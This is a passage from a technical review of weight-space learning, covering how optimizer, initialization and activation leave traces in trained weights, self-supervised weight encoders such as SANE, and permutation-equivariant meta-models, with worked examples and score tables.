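The optimizer map is nearly uniform across positions, except for a strong peak near the first layers. The maps for separate parts of the network show stripes of higher accuracy for the optimizer and the activation function. These stripes are probably where biases and stored averages tend to fall in the list.

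The map for starting weights shows that their trace fades during training. It fades fastest in the first layers, which adapt to the images, and in the last one or two, which adapt to the labels. At the end of training, the deep classifier can still easily detect the trace even in the layers where it is weakest.

These maps have two limitations. First, a position such as 40% falls in different layers in different architectures, which blurs the boundaries. Second, the researchers trained the fragment classifiers only on the last two checkpoints of each run. Low accuracy at an early checkpoint could therefore mean that the trace hasn't formed yet, or that it differs from the late version the classifier learned. At the very start of training, no classifier can identify the optimizer better than chance, because no update has taken place.

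### How Adam and SGD leave different weights

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient g. With learning rate η, the change is −η · g. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides one by the square root of the other:

change = −η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is the average gradient and v is the average squared gradient, both corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is a constant g, then m = g and √v = |g|, so the size of the gradient cancels and nearly every step has length η.

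Take two weights whose gradients stay at 2 and 0.02 for 100 updates, with a learning rate of 0.001. They move these distances:

| Optimizer | Weight with gradient 2 | Weight with gradient 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Adam | 0.1 | 0.1 |

SGD moves one weight 100 times as far as the other, while Adam moves both equally. Momentum, which the SGD runs in this zoo used, lengthens SGD's steps but doesn't change the ratio. How far Adam moves a weight depends on whether the gradient keeps its sign. If the gradient alternated between 2 and −2, Adam's running average of it, m, would shrink to about 5% of the gradient's size, and the weight would barely move.

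An SGD network should therefore contain many weights that have barely left their starting values and some that have moved a lot. In an Adam network, the weights should move by more similar amounts. RMSProp also divides by the size of recent gradients, so it should resemble Adam. The difference between SGD and these two optimizers is easiest to see in the biases, because they all start at zero.

Batch normalization may exaggerate this effect in the biases. It subtracts each neuron's average total, so a constant added just before it doesn't change the output. If it directly follows the layer, as the description of the architecture suggests, the layer's biases have a true gradient of zero and SGD leaves them almost exactly where they started. Adam, however, can amplify rounding errors in the gradient. If rounding gave a bias a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, the same value as Adam's ε in these networks,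 each step would be η · 10⁻⁸/(10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸), or half the learning rate. These steps could add up to visible biases that make the network identifiable as trained with Adam. Eilertsen and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it can't be the only one, because bias patterns also differed by optimizer in the Small CNN Zoo, whose networks have no batch normalization.

### Why the starting weights survive

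A trained weight is its starting value plus the changes from training, and in large layers those changes can be small compared with the starting value. In the layer with 65,536 connection weights (512 inputs and 128 outputs), the Glorot methods give the starting weights a variance of 2/(512 + 128), or a standard deviation of about 0.056. The "normal" option gives them a standard deviation of 1, about 18 times as large. Training would have to change the weights drastically to hide that difference.

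The two Glorot methods are harder to tell apart because their variances are equal. The uniform version draws no weights outside ±0.097, while an ordinary normal distribution with the same variance puts about 8% of its weights there. If training adds independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.01, the layer's standard deviation rises by less than 2% and the edges of the uniform distribution blur only slightly. Changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 would hide both shapes. The trace of the initialization should therefore last where weights move little, as it does in the middle of the networks.

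Groups of nearly identical neurons would reveal that a network's weights were initialized to a constant. Neurons that start with identical weights compute the same thing and receive the same updates until dropout or rounding errors make them differ.

In the 2024 study, Eilertsen and colleagues split each network's list of weights into 32 equal stretches and computed a 32-bin histogram for each, which gives 1,024 numbers whatever the architecture. Linear classifiers recovered the dataset, batch size, optimizer, activation function and initialization method better overall from these coarse histograms than from whole-network statistics or compressed raw weights. The bins run from −5 to 5, so each is about 0.31 wide. In the layer described above, the two bins next to zero hold all the starting weights from the uniform Glorot method and practically all those from the normal one. The histograms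 can therefore hardly show the difference in shape between the two distributions, and much of the success in recovering the initialization method must come from methods that are easier to tell apart.

A network's training hyperparameters can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In the same study, the researchers mapped the networks by the similarity of their histograms, and two MNIST networks from the same cluster had accuracies of 99.0% and 19.6%.

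### How stored averages reveal the activation function

During training, batch normalization computes averages within each batch. A finished network may have to classify one image at a time, so it also stores a running average and variance of each neuron's responses to the training images. These are saved among the weights.

The average that batch normalization stores depends on the activation function in the previous layer. If the normalized weighted sums of each neuron in that layer follow a standard normal distribution, the neuron's average output is about 0.40 with ReLU, 0.16 with ELU, 0.50 with sigmoid and 0 with tanh. For a neuron in the next layer whose incoming weights add up to 2 and whose bias is 0, the stored average would then be about 0.80, 0.32, 1.00 or 0, respectively.

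ReLU and sigmoid outputs have similar averages here, but under the same assumptions ReLU outputs have a variance of about 0.34 and sigmoid outputs about 0.04, so the stored variances in the next layer also differ. In practice, the learned scale and shift make the two activations harder to tell apart, but a classifier can combine the stored values from many neurons without any images.

The stored averages can't be the whole explanation, because removing them hardly affected the deep classifiers in the preliminary experiment. The activation function also determines which gradients reach the connection weights. For example, a ReLU neuron passes back no gradient when its total input is negative, whereas a tanh neuron always passes back some.

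### When repeated seeds make recovery look easy

The 2022 *Model Zoos* collection offers a second test, with exact scores. Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues fitted linear models to predict how they had initialized each network and which activation function it used. One version of their zoos has new seeds throughout, and another reuses the same seeds for every combination of settings. These are the accuracies for initialization in four zoos of small networks, from raw weights and from per-layer statistics:

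| Images | Raw weights, new seeds | Raw weights, repeated seeds | Statistics, new seeds | Statistics, repeated seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42.6% | 94.3% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| SVHN | 38.2% | 67.3% | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 72.0% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| STL-10 | 41.3% | 98.1% | 93.9% | 91.3% |

When seeds are repeated, networks with the same seed and initialization method start from identical weights. A linear model can memorise these few starting points and recognise what remains of them after training. It can't do this with new seeds, and accuracy from raw weights falls by 29 to 57 percentage points. Most initialization methods draw positive and negative weights equally often, so the weight at any given position isn't reliably higher under one method than another. A linear model can't measure the spread of raw weights, but the weight statistics include it, and accuracy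 from these statistics is about the same with repeated and new seeds.

The differences between datasets mostly fit the idea that initialization is easier to recover when training changes the weights less. It is easiest to recover on STL-10, which has about a tenth as many training images as the other datasets and therefore far fewer updates per epoch at the same batch size. MNIST fits less well, because initialization is easier to recover there than on CIFAR-10 even though MNIST has more training images.

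The statistics also predicted the activation function with 63% to 86% accuracy across the zoos of small networks. The benchmark includes the training epoch among its targets, so it presumably mixes early checkpoints with late ones. The initialization is much easier to recover from a barely trained network than from a finished one, so these scores may overstate how well the method works.

### Learning rate and batch size

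Learning rate is the only setting that the 2020 study varied but did not try to predict. The 2022 benchmark doesn't report scores for it either. The caption of its main results table mentions scores for learning rate and dropout, but the table has no columns for them. Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues write that hyperparameters in general were very predictable, but the printed scores support this only for initialization and the activation function.

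Learning rate may be hard to recover because a change in batch size can offset its effect on the weights, which may also explain the failure with batch size. If gradients are steady, Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate times the number of updates. With 45,000 training images, an epoch has about 1,406 updates at a batch size of 32 and 176 at a batch size of 256. A learning rate of 0.0005 with the smaller batches moves the weight about 0.7 per epoch, and so does a rate of 0.004 with the larger ones. Both combinations lie within the ranges that Eilertsen and colleagues used.

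The weights may therefore reveal the ratio of learning rate to batch size better than either number alone. Training length adds further ambiguity, because twice as many updates at half the learning rate cover the same distance if the gradients stay constant. Real gradients vary, and small batches make them noisier, which could help a classifier separate the two settings. A fair test would be to predict the learning rate of networks trained with the same batch size and number of updates, then compare the score with one from a zoo in which all three vary.

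### Larger networks

The vision transformers fine-tuned by Falk and colleagues give the best indication of what happens in a bigger, more modern architecture. SGD barely moved their weights, while AdamW moved them much further, especially at high learning rates. Within some settings, the distance from the original weights also varies little between networks. Among networks above 65% accuracy, its standard deviation is only 1.0 with SGD, and 9.4 at the lowest learning rate, where nearly all of these networks used AdamW. Someone with both the original and the fine-tuned weights could recognise SGD from the distance alone and roughly guess the learning rate of an AdamW network.

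The task is much harder without the original pre-trained network. The length of a whole weight vector in this zoo averages 1,885, with a standard deviation of 444, so the differences between pre-trained networks hide the tiny changes made by SGD. The original should be easy to identify from a list of candidates, since fine-tuned networks lie about 325 from their original on average, while pre-trained networks lie about 2,750 from each other.

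Reconstructing a whole family tree of networks is less reliable. Falk and colleagues tested MoTHeR, a method that infers from simple weight features which network descends from which. They scored it with F1, which is 1 if every link is right and falls with missed or false links. MoTHeR scored 0.82 when the descendants were successive checkpoints of one run, but 0.08 when they differed in learning rate and 0 when they differed in optimizer.

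These distances show that the settings leave a measurable trace, but they don't show that a classifier can identify the settings from the final weights alone. The main-text experiments in that study are about family trees and weight averaging. The pilot experiment by Schürholt and colleagues on the phase-transition zoos didn't try to predict training settings, and the settings of the ResNet-18s from 2022 weren't varied. The direct evidence that optimizer, initialization and activation function can be recovered therefore comes from convolutional networks with fewer than 400,000 weights, all trained from scratch.

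## What do encoders trained without labels learn about accuracy and training epoch?

The accuracy predictors described so far learn from networks labelled with their measured accuracy. In self-supervised learning, an encoder instead learns to compress weights into a code by solving a task whose answer is in the weights themselves, such as rebuilding them from the code. A simple model then learns to predict accuracy or other properties from the code. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) introduced this approach for network weights in *Hyper-Representations*. They argued that a predictor trained on one label may overfit to a few features that suit that label, while a code learned without labels could be useful for predicting many properties.

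### Rebuilding weights and matching reordered copies

The encoder g turns a list of weights w into a shorter code z = g(w), and a decoder h tries to turn the code back into the weights. The reconstruction loss is the average squared error over M networks:

L_rec = (1/M) · Σ ‖wᵢ − h(g(wᵢ))‖²

A second loss, called contrastive, compares codes with each other. The researchers make two altered copies of every network in a batch. The loss is low if the codes of two copies of the same network are similar and the codes of different networks are not. For copy i and its partner j, it is

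L_con = −ln( e^(sim(i, j)/s) / Σ e^(sim(i, k)/s) )

where the sum runs over all copies k in the batch except i itself. Here sim is the cosine similarity of two codes (after a small extra network has transformed them), which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and s is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Take a batch of two networks, so four copies, with s = 0.5. If copy i has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the other two, its loss is 0.34. If it is equally similar to all three, the loss rises to ln 3, or 1.10.

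The full loss is a weighted sum, β · L_rec + (1 − β) · L_con. For some zoos, the researchers used a simpler contrastive term that only rewards similarity between copies of the same network.

The most important way to alter a copy of a network is to reorder its neurons, which leaves its function unchanged. Schürholt and colleagues prove that if the original and the reordered copy are trained further in the same way, the copy remains a reordered version of the original. They decided against rescaling neurons because a rescaled network computes the same function but gets different gradients. They also sometimes set a random stretch of 3% to 30% of the weights to zero.

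The encoder and decoder are transformers. In the best version, each item in the input sequence holds all the incoming weights of one neuron or filter, and an extra item collects information from the others to form the code. A linear model then predicts each property from the code. The researchers kept all checkpoints from each training run on the same side of the split.

### A good copy can be a poor description

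The clearest comparison of the two losses uses a toy zoo. Its 1,000 networks have 100 weights each, classify 4 × 4 images of four Tetris shapes, and differ only in their seeds. The encoder compresses the 100 weights into 50 numbers. These are the R² scores on held-out networks, at all stages of training:

| Input to the linear model | Rebuilt weights | Epoch | Accuracy | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
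| Code, reconstruction loss only | 0.961 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.699 |
| Code, contrastive loss only | no decoder | 0.967 | 0.908 | 0.825 |
| Code, both losses | 0.841 | 0.970 | 0.902 | 0.819 |
| Per-layer weight statistics | not applicable | 0.964 | 0.869 | 0.810 |
| Raw weights | not applicable | 0.554 | 0.491 | 0.439 |

The encoder trained only to rebuild weights rebuilds them best, but its code predicts accuracy much worse than plain weight statistics do. The contrastive encoder can't rebuild the weights, but it gives the best accuracy predictions in the table. A likely reason is that a code has to store the order of the neurons to rebuild weights position by position, although the order has no effect on accuracy. The contrastive loss rewards the encoder for ignoring this order.

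Without altered copies, the encoder with both losses rebuilt held-out networks with an R² of only 0.492. Reordering raised this to 0.729, and erasing stretches of weights as well raised it to 0.841. But reordering is unusually easy here. The toy networks have five hidden neurons, so there are only 5! = 120 orderings, and the researchers used 120. For the Small CNN Zoo, with its roughly 10⁴⁰ orderings, an encoder can train on only a tiny sample and has to generalize to the rest. (Encoders with exact symmetry avoid this problem.)

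### Scores on the Small CNN Zoo

Schürholt and colleagues also trained encoders on the Small CNN Zoo, using nine checkpoints from each of its training runs. The R² scores of linear models given weight statistics or the learned code were:

| Dataset | Epoch, statistics | Epoch, code | Accuracy, statistics | Accuracy, code | Gap, statistics | Gap, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.332 | 0.500 | 0.815 | 0.949 | 0.244 | 0.274 |
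| Fashion MNIST | 0.346 | 0.513 | 0.785 | 0.962 | 0.411 | 0.490 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.303 | 0.533 | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.374 | 0.404 |
| SVHN | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.821 | 0.911 | 0.422 | 0.442 |

The code predicts better than the statistics in every case, by a wide margin for accuracy and epoch and a small one for the generalization gap. On Fashion MNIST, a linear model given the raw weights predicts the gap almost as well as the code does, with a score of 0.481. Networks in this zoo barely overfit, so the gap varies little between them.

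The code's advantage over weight statistics in predicting accuracy is probably smaller than it looks. Linear models predict accuracy from weight statistics much less well than boosted trees do, and the trees of Unterthiner and colleagues scored at least 0.984 with statistics from the same zoo, higher than anything in this table. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the trees predicted accuracy only for finished networks and the linear models predicted it for every checkpoint. But the code is itself the output of a large nonlinear network, with up to 65 million weights in this study, so a fairer comparison would give the statistics a nonlinear predictor too. The 2021 results do show that an encoder trained without accuracy labels can arrange information about accuracy so that a linear model can use it.

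The same study also reports scores for the learning rate, which Eilertsen and colleagues did not test. The code predicts it with an R² between 0.371 and 0.491, compared with 0.323 to 0.356 for the statistics. The weights of these small networks therefore contain some information about the learning rate, but a linear model explains less than half of its variance.

### Why the training epoch can be easy to read

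Predicting the epoch means estimating how long a network had trained by a given checkpoint. This is very easy when all the networks share their settings. In a zoo of 1,000 MNIST networks that differ only in their seeds, weight statistics predict the epoch with an R² of 0.977, and the encoder's code predicts it with an R² of 0.973.

The simplest explanation is that training moves weights steadily away from their starting values. If every run takes steps of similar size, the distance covered indicates how long the network has trained. The predictor isn't given the random starting weights, but it doesn't need them, because training also changes the distribution of the weights. For example, adding independent changes to random starting weights increases their variance. In this MNIST zoo, even the mean of all the weights is strongly correlated with accuracy. A linear model can compute that mean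 from the raw weights, which may be why the raw weights reach 0.845 for the epoch.

The distance that a network's weights have moved should predict the epoch less well when a zoo mixes learning rates. Suppose that each weight moves a distance equal to the learning rate times the number of epochs, and that a zoo contains equal numbers of runs with rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. A network whose weights have moved a given distance could have trained briefly at a high rate or ten times as long at a tenth of that rate. If the checkpoints are spread evenly over training, the best linear prediction of the epoch from the distance has an R² of only about 0.15, compared with 1 for a single learning rate.

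Dividing the distance by the learning rate would give the epoch, but a linear model can't divide one feature by another, even if the code contains both. An encoder could do the division itself, but neither of its training losses rewards doing so.

Schürholt and colleagues trained a second Tetris zoo with these three learning rates. The R² for epoch fell from 0.970 to 0.167 with the code and from 0.964 to 0.163 with statistics. This is close to the simple model's 0.15, but the match may be a coincidence, because the networks in this zoo also differ in activation function and initialization method. Accuracy stayed fairly predictable, with an R² of 0.837 from the code. The results were similar on MNIST when the researchers varied six training settings, including the learning rate, and drew a new seed for each run. There, the code's R² was 0.041 for epoch and 0.857 for accuracy.

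None of these comparisons isolates the learning rate, so they don't establish how much of the drop it causes. The 2022 *Model Zoos* collection by Schürholt and colleagues has the data for a cleaner test. It includes MNIST networks trained with varied settings at two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.0001, with 51 checkpoints saved per run. One could fit an epoch predictor to the networks from each learning rate separately and to both sets together, then compare the scores.

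The Small CNN Zoo is a partial exception to this pattern. Its learning rates also differ by up to a factor of 100, yet the code predicts the epoch there with an R² of 0.50 to 0.53. Schürholt and colleagues say that all its networks share one seed, which may explain the result. As with the repeated seeds in the *Model Zoos* collection, the starting points also appear in the predictor's training data, which makes it easier to measure how far a network has moved. In their visualisation of the MNIST networks, the training runs follow only a few distinct paths through weight space.

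### Accuracy scores that may come from the clock

When the networks in a zoo differ only in their random seed, features that predict the training epoch can also predict accuracy well. These networks have similar learning curves, so most of the variation in accuracy is between early and late checkpoints. Suppose accuracy along the average learning curve has a standard deviation of 20 points, and individual networks deviate from that curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. A predictor that used only the epoch and the average curve would have an R² of 20²/(20² + 3²), or about 0.98, but it couldn't distinguish a good network from a bad one at the same epoch.

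In the MNIST zoo with varied seeds, statistics predict accuracy with a score of 0.987 and the code with a score of 0.989. These scores pool all the checkpoints, so they can't show how much the predictors capture beyond the stage of training. Scoring each epoch separately would show this. The zoos with varied settings are better evidence, because the code predicts accuracy well there even when it barely predicts the epoch.

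### SANE and larger networks

The 2021 encoder takes all the weights at once, so its size grows with the network's and it works for only one architecture. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) removed both limits with SANE (Sequential Autoencoder for Neural Embeddings).

SANE arranges each layer's weights as a table with one row per neuron or filter, cuts the rows into pieces of 288 weights, called tokens, and fills incomplete tokens with zeros. For example, a filter of size 3 × 3 with 64 input channels has 576 weights and becomes two tokens. A layer with 64 such filters becomes 128 tokens, and a whole ResNet-18 becomes about 50,000. Each token comes with three numbers that give its position in the network, its layer, and its position within the layer.

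SANE trains on only short windows of consecutive tokens, typically 256 for a ResNet-18. It uses the same two kinds of loss as before, but the reconstruction loss skips the zeros added as filler. The neurons of every network are first reordered to match a reference network as closely as possible, which reduced the reconstruction loss on held-out networks from 0.167 to 0.082. The researchers leave out the averages and variances stored by batch normalization.

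SANE produces 128 numbers for each token. Averaging these over all the tokens gives a code of 128 numbers for the whole network, however large it is. The R² scores of linear models given this code or per-layer statistics were:

| Networks | Accuracy, statistics | Accuracy, SANE | Epoch, statistics | Epoch, SANE | Gap, statistics | Gap, SANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.393 | 0.402 |
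| Small, SVHN | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.760 |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.771 | 0.909 | 0.772 |
| Small, STL-10 | 0.919 | 0.305 | 0.977 | 0.344 | 0.858 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.802 | 0.795 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On the ResNet-18s, SANE does about as well as the statistics. Their scores for the generalization gap are also close on the other two ResNet-18 zoos, at 0.512 for SANE and 0.490 for the statistics on CIFAR-10, and 0.879 and 0.882 on CIFAR-100. SANE predicts accuracy with an R² of 0.879 on CIFAR-10 and 0.922 on CIFAR-100, which Schürholt and colleagues describe as matching the statistics. These ResNet-18s differ only in their seeds, so the nearly perfect epoch scores are unsurprising and the accuracy scores are hard to interpret.

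SANE does worse on small networks than the paper's summary suggests. The paper concludes that SANE matches the baselines, but its main results table omits STL-10, where SANE scores around 0.3 and the statistics score 0.86 or more. SANE is also clearly behind on CIFAR-10, partly because the token codes are averaged. Giving the linear model the codes of all the tokens instead raises the CIFAR-10 score for accuracy from 0.885 to 0.947, still below the 0.965 of the statistics. This isn't practical for large networks, because the input grows with the number of tokens.

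The researchers varied the window length from 32 to 2,048 tokens and saw no substantial effect on the loss during training. They suggest that even 2,048 tokens may be too few to capture useful context in a ResNet, or that context may matter less than they had assumed. If context matters little, the averaged code would mostly summarise individual tokens, which is close to what weight statistics do.

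In another test, the researchers applied a SANE encoder trained on ResNet-18s to published ImageNet networks of different depths. They measured how much the token codes vary within each layer and averaged this over the layers. Networks with a higher average were more accurate. But deeper networks are generally more accurate, and they also have more of the middle layers, where this variation is high. As with many of the norms discussed earlier, the measure may mainly track depth.

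### Training on more varied networks

Later work has concentrated on generating new weights, so it adds little about prediction. Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025), in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, trained SANE on zoos from several image datasets at once. They judged it by the accuracy of the networks it generated, and this accuracy was higher when the training data was more varied. This result does not show whether more varied data also improves predictions of accuracy or epoch.

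SANE originally needed a separate encoder for each combination of architecture and dataset. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) trains a single encoder on networks from Hugging Face, a public repository. Its main experiments also concern generated weights, and its prediction results are in an appendix.

*WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) adds information about the training data through a second encoder, which turns a sample of a dataset's images into a code. A contrastive loss pulls this code towards the codes of networks trained on that dataset. This makes it easier to find the networks in a collection whose training data most resemble a given sample, but it concerns the dataset rather than accuracy or epoch. Asefaw and colleagues report that information about the dataset is spread evenly across a network's tokens, whereas Eilertsen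 and colleagues had found the dataset easier to recognise from the convolutional layers. The results may differ because WeightCLIP trains every token's code to match the dataset.

### Similar weights, different behaviour

Meynent and colleagues (2025) found in *Structure Is Not Enough* that a decoder can rebuild a network's weights almost perfectly without reproducing its behaviour, so the rebuilt network may not work.

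For example, suppose a network has two layers with 1,000 connection weights each. The weights have a mean of zero in both layers, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.05 in the second. If the decoder rebuilds the first layer perfectly but replaces every weight in the second with zero, its squared error is 1,000 · 0.05² = 2.5, out of a total sum of squares of 1,002.5. The R² for the rebuilt weights is 0.998, but the network gives the same answer for every image because no information about the image passes through the second layer.

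Falk and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. Without a correction for scale, SANE squashed the weights of layers with narrow distributions towards their mean. They fixed this by standardising each token's contribution to the loss, and warn that distorting even a single layer can be catastrophic for a generated network.

So a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the code contains what determines accuracy. In the Tetris zoo, the code that reconstructed the weights best was the worst of the three at predicting accuracy.

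A code can also predict accuracy well without describing what the network does. In the invented example, the code needs no information about the narrow layer. If the spread of the other layer's weights grows during training, a linear model could use that spread to predict accuracy across a zoo. The model would give the same prediction for a network even if someone shuffled or erased the narrow layer. Unterthiner and colleagues ran a shuffling test of this kind on their trees. The same test on a self-supervised encoder would show whether its accuracy predictions fall when the network stops working.

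## What is gained by building neuron symmetry into the predictor?

The self-supervised encoders had to learn that the order of neurons doesn't matter by training on reordered copies of networks. Since 2023, researchers have built meta-models that don't need these copies because their design guarantees the same prediction for every ordering. Predictors based on weight statistics also have this property, but the newer meta-models use every raw weight.

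### What reordering does to the weights

A network with one hidden layer computes

y = V · σ(U · x + b) + c

Here x is the input and σ is the activation function. U holds the incoming weights, with one row per hidden neuron, and b holds the hidden biases. V holds the outgoing weights, with one column per hidden neuron, and c holds the output biases.

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Reordering the hidden neurons moves the rows of U, the entries of b and the columns of V together:

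U → P · U, b → P · b, V → V · Pᵀ

The output doesn't change, because σ acts on each neuron separately, so σ(P · z) = P · σ(z), and because Pᵀ · P is the identity matrix:

V · Pᵀ · σ(P · U · x + P · b) + c = V · Pᵀ · P · σ(U · x + b) + c = y

In a deeper network, the matrix between two hidden layers has rows that move with one layer and columns that move with the other.

### Which combinations of weights are allowed?

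A meta-model layer takes all the numbers in U, b, V and c and returns new numbers in the same arrangement. In an unrestricted linear layer, each new number is a weighted sum of all the old ones with its own coefficients. An equivariant layer has the added constraint that reordering the input neurons must reorder the new numbers in the same way.

Consider the new number U′ⱼₖ, at the position of the weight from input k to hidden neuron j. The layer multiplies each old weight Uₚ_q by some coefficient. Relabelling the neurons changes j, k, p and q, but it can't change the rule, so two coefficients must be equal whenever a relabelling turns one pair of positions into the other. Suppose for now that inputs and outputs can be reordered too. Then relabelling preserves only two facts: whether p and j are the same neuron, and whether q and k are the same input. That leaves four coefficients for the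 whole of U:

| Position of the old weight | What the coefficient multiplies |
|---|---|
| Same neuron, same input | the entry itself |
| Same neuron, different input | the rest of its row |
| Different neuron, same input | the rest of its column |
| Different neuron, different input | everything else in U |

The rest of a row is the row's sum minus the entry, so the layer can equally well use the entry, the row mean, the column mean and the overall mean. For the outgoing weights in V, the only question is whether they belong to neuron j. They contribute the mean of neuron j's outgoing weights and the overall mean of V. By the same argument, the hidden biases contribute neuron j's own bias and their overall mean, while the output biases contribute only their mean. The full rule is

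U′ⱼₖ = d · Uⱼₖ + r · (mean of row j) + s · (mean of column k) + t · (mean outgoing weight of neuron j) + u · bⱼ + m

where m is a weighted sum of the overall means of U, V, b and c. The new values of b, V and c follow similar rules. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, prove that every linear layer with this symmetry has this form, for networks of any depth.

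The rules above greatly reduce the number of coefficients. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 2,110 weights and biases, so an unrestricted linear layer on them needs 2,110² coefficients, or about 4.5 million. Under the rules it needs 32, however wide the network's layers are.

A classifier's inputs and outputs have fixed meanings, so swapping the outputs for "cat" and "dog" changes what the network does. If only hidden neurons can be reordered, a coefficient may also depend on which input or output it concerns, and the count for the example rises to 1,402. Zhou and colleagues built this hidden-only version and a smaller one that treats every layer as reorderable. The hidden-only version fits the true symmetry, but its size grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs. In the smaller version, attaching position labels to the input and output neurons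 can restore their lost identities.

### Two neurons, swapped

Take two inputs, one output and two hidden neurons, A and B:

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Row mean | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 5, 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

The column means of U are 3 and 2, and its overall mean is 2.5. Let the layer add up the entry, twice the row mean, minus the column mean, twice the overall mean, the outgoing weight and the bias. The new number for A's first weight is

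1 + 2 · 2 − 3 + 2 · 2.5 + 4 + 2 = 13

The other three are 16 for A's second weight, and 11 and 8 for B's two weights, so the new matrix has rows (13, 16) and (11, 8).

Listing B before A moves the row means, biases and outgoing weights with their neurons, but leaves the column means and the overall mean the same. The layer then returns the same rows as before in the new order, (11, 8) and (13, 16).

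An ordinary layer fails this check. If it doubles whatever is in the first row and copies the second, it returns (2, 6) and (5, 1) for the original order but (10, 2) and (1, 3) after the swap, so the swap changes the values in the rows and not just their order.

### From many numbers to one prediction

The accuracy prediction must be a single number that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Zhou and colleagues stack several equivariant layers with a nonlinear function between them, then average each block over every direction that can be reordered. An ordinary neural network predicts accuracy from these averages. In the example, the four new numbers have a mean of 12 in either order.

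The nonlinear functions are essential because averaging the output of purely linear equivariant layers gives only a weighted sum of the means of U, V, b and c, which is less information than StatNN receives. A nonlinear step lets the meta-model detect information that per-layer statistics don't contain, such as which incoming weight goes with which outgoing weight.

For example, two networks might each have one input, one output, two ReLU neurons and no biases. The neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are (1, 1) and (3, 3) in the first network, and (1, 3) and (3, 1) in the second. StatNN can't tell the networks apart because both have incoming weights of 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 1 and 3. But for positive x, the first network computes 10x and the second computes 6x. An equivariant layer can add each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and subtract 4, which gives −2 and 2 for the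 first network and 0 and 0 for the second. Applying ReLU and then averaging gives 1 for the first network and 0 for the second.

Shuffling the weights within a layer destroys this kind of information. A meta-model of this type could therefore detect that a shuffled network no longer works, but it need not use the information if statistics are enough to rank the networks it was fitted on.

### Tensor layers and graphs

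Two groups developed the layers derived above at about the same time. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, worked out all the linear layers for hidden-neuron symmetry in fully connected networks. Each layer is a grid of blocks, and each block maps one weight matrix or bias vector to another. Averaging over neurons, copying a value to many positions, and ordinary dense layers are enough to build every block. According to Zhou and colleagues, these layers are mathematically equivalent to their own hidden-only version, which they extended to convolutional networks.

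Extending the layer to the convolutional networks in the Small CNN Zoo is simple. The weight between two filters in these networks is a small grid of numbers. Because each position in the grid has a fixed meaning, the layer keeps the grid as a list attached to one entry and reorders only whole entries.

These tensor layers, which operate directly on weight matrices, suit one architecture at a time because their blocks depend on the number and order of the input network's layers. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas et al., 2024) avoids this restriction by representing the input network as a graph, with each neuron as a node and each weight as an edge. Biases become node features, and a convolutional filter becomes a list of features on an edge.

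A graph neural network then updates the nodes in rounds. In each round, node i collects a message from every neighbour j:

mᵢ = Σⱼ MSG(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ), then hᵢ ← UPD(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the current description of node i, eᵢⱼ describes the edge, and MSG and UPD are small neural networks that all nodes share. Permutation symmetry is automatic because every node uses the same networks and a sum doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours. After the last round, the meta-model pools the node descriptions into one prediction.

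Message passing can reproduce the input network's computation. If a node's feature is its activation and the message is the edge's weight times that activation, one round computes the next layer's weighted sums. Kofinas and colleagues therefore let edge features multiply node features inside their messages. They also update the edges, because they hold most of the input information, and add reversed edges so that information can travel from later layers to earlier ones.

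The graph alone doesn't show which input or output is which, so every input and output node gets its own learned label, while all neurons in one hidden layer share a label. In one task, each input network stores a handwritten digit, and the meta-model has to recognise the digit from the weights. Without the labels, accuracy on this task fell by 7.5 percentage points for the graph neural network and by 14.5 points for a transformer version.

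Lim and colleagues developed a similar approach, called graph metanetworks. Graphs can also represent activation functions as node features and skip connections as extra edges, so one meta-model can process many architectures.

### What these encoders can express

Forcing a layer to share coefficients might prevent it from computing something useful. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) settle much of this question for meta-models that process fully connected networks. They prove that the layers of Navon and colleagues, both versions of Zhou and colleagues' layers, and the graph methods can all approximate the same functions. The one exception, an attention-based design called neural functional transformers, matches the others only under a condition on the biases.

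Their theorems distinguish properties of the function a network computes from properties of its weights. A network's average loss on a fixed set of images depends only on its function, but the norm of the weights can differ between two networks that compute the same function. The optimizer and the training epoch, if they can be recovered at all, are also properties of the weights.

For properties that depend only on the function a network computes, no condition on the biases is needed. These encoders can approximate any such continuous property as closely as desired on any closed, bounded set of weights. The proof starts from the result of Navon and colleagues that such encoders can imitate a forward pass on any chosen input. If two networks compute different functions, some encoder therefore gives different outputs for them. A general theorem then shows that encoders that can distinguish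 functions in this way can also approximate their continuous properties.

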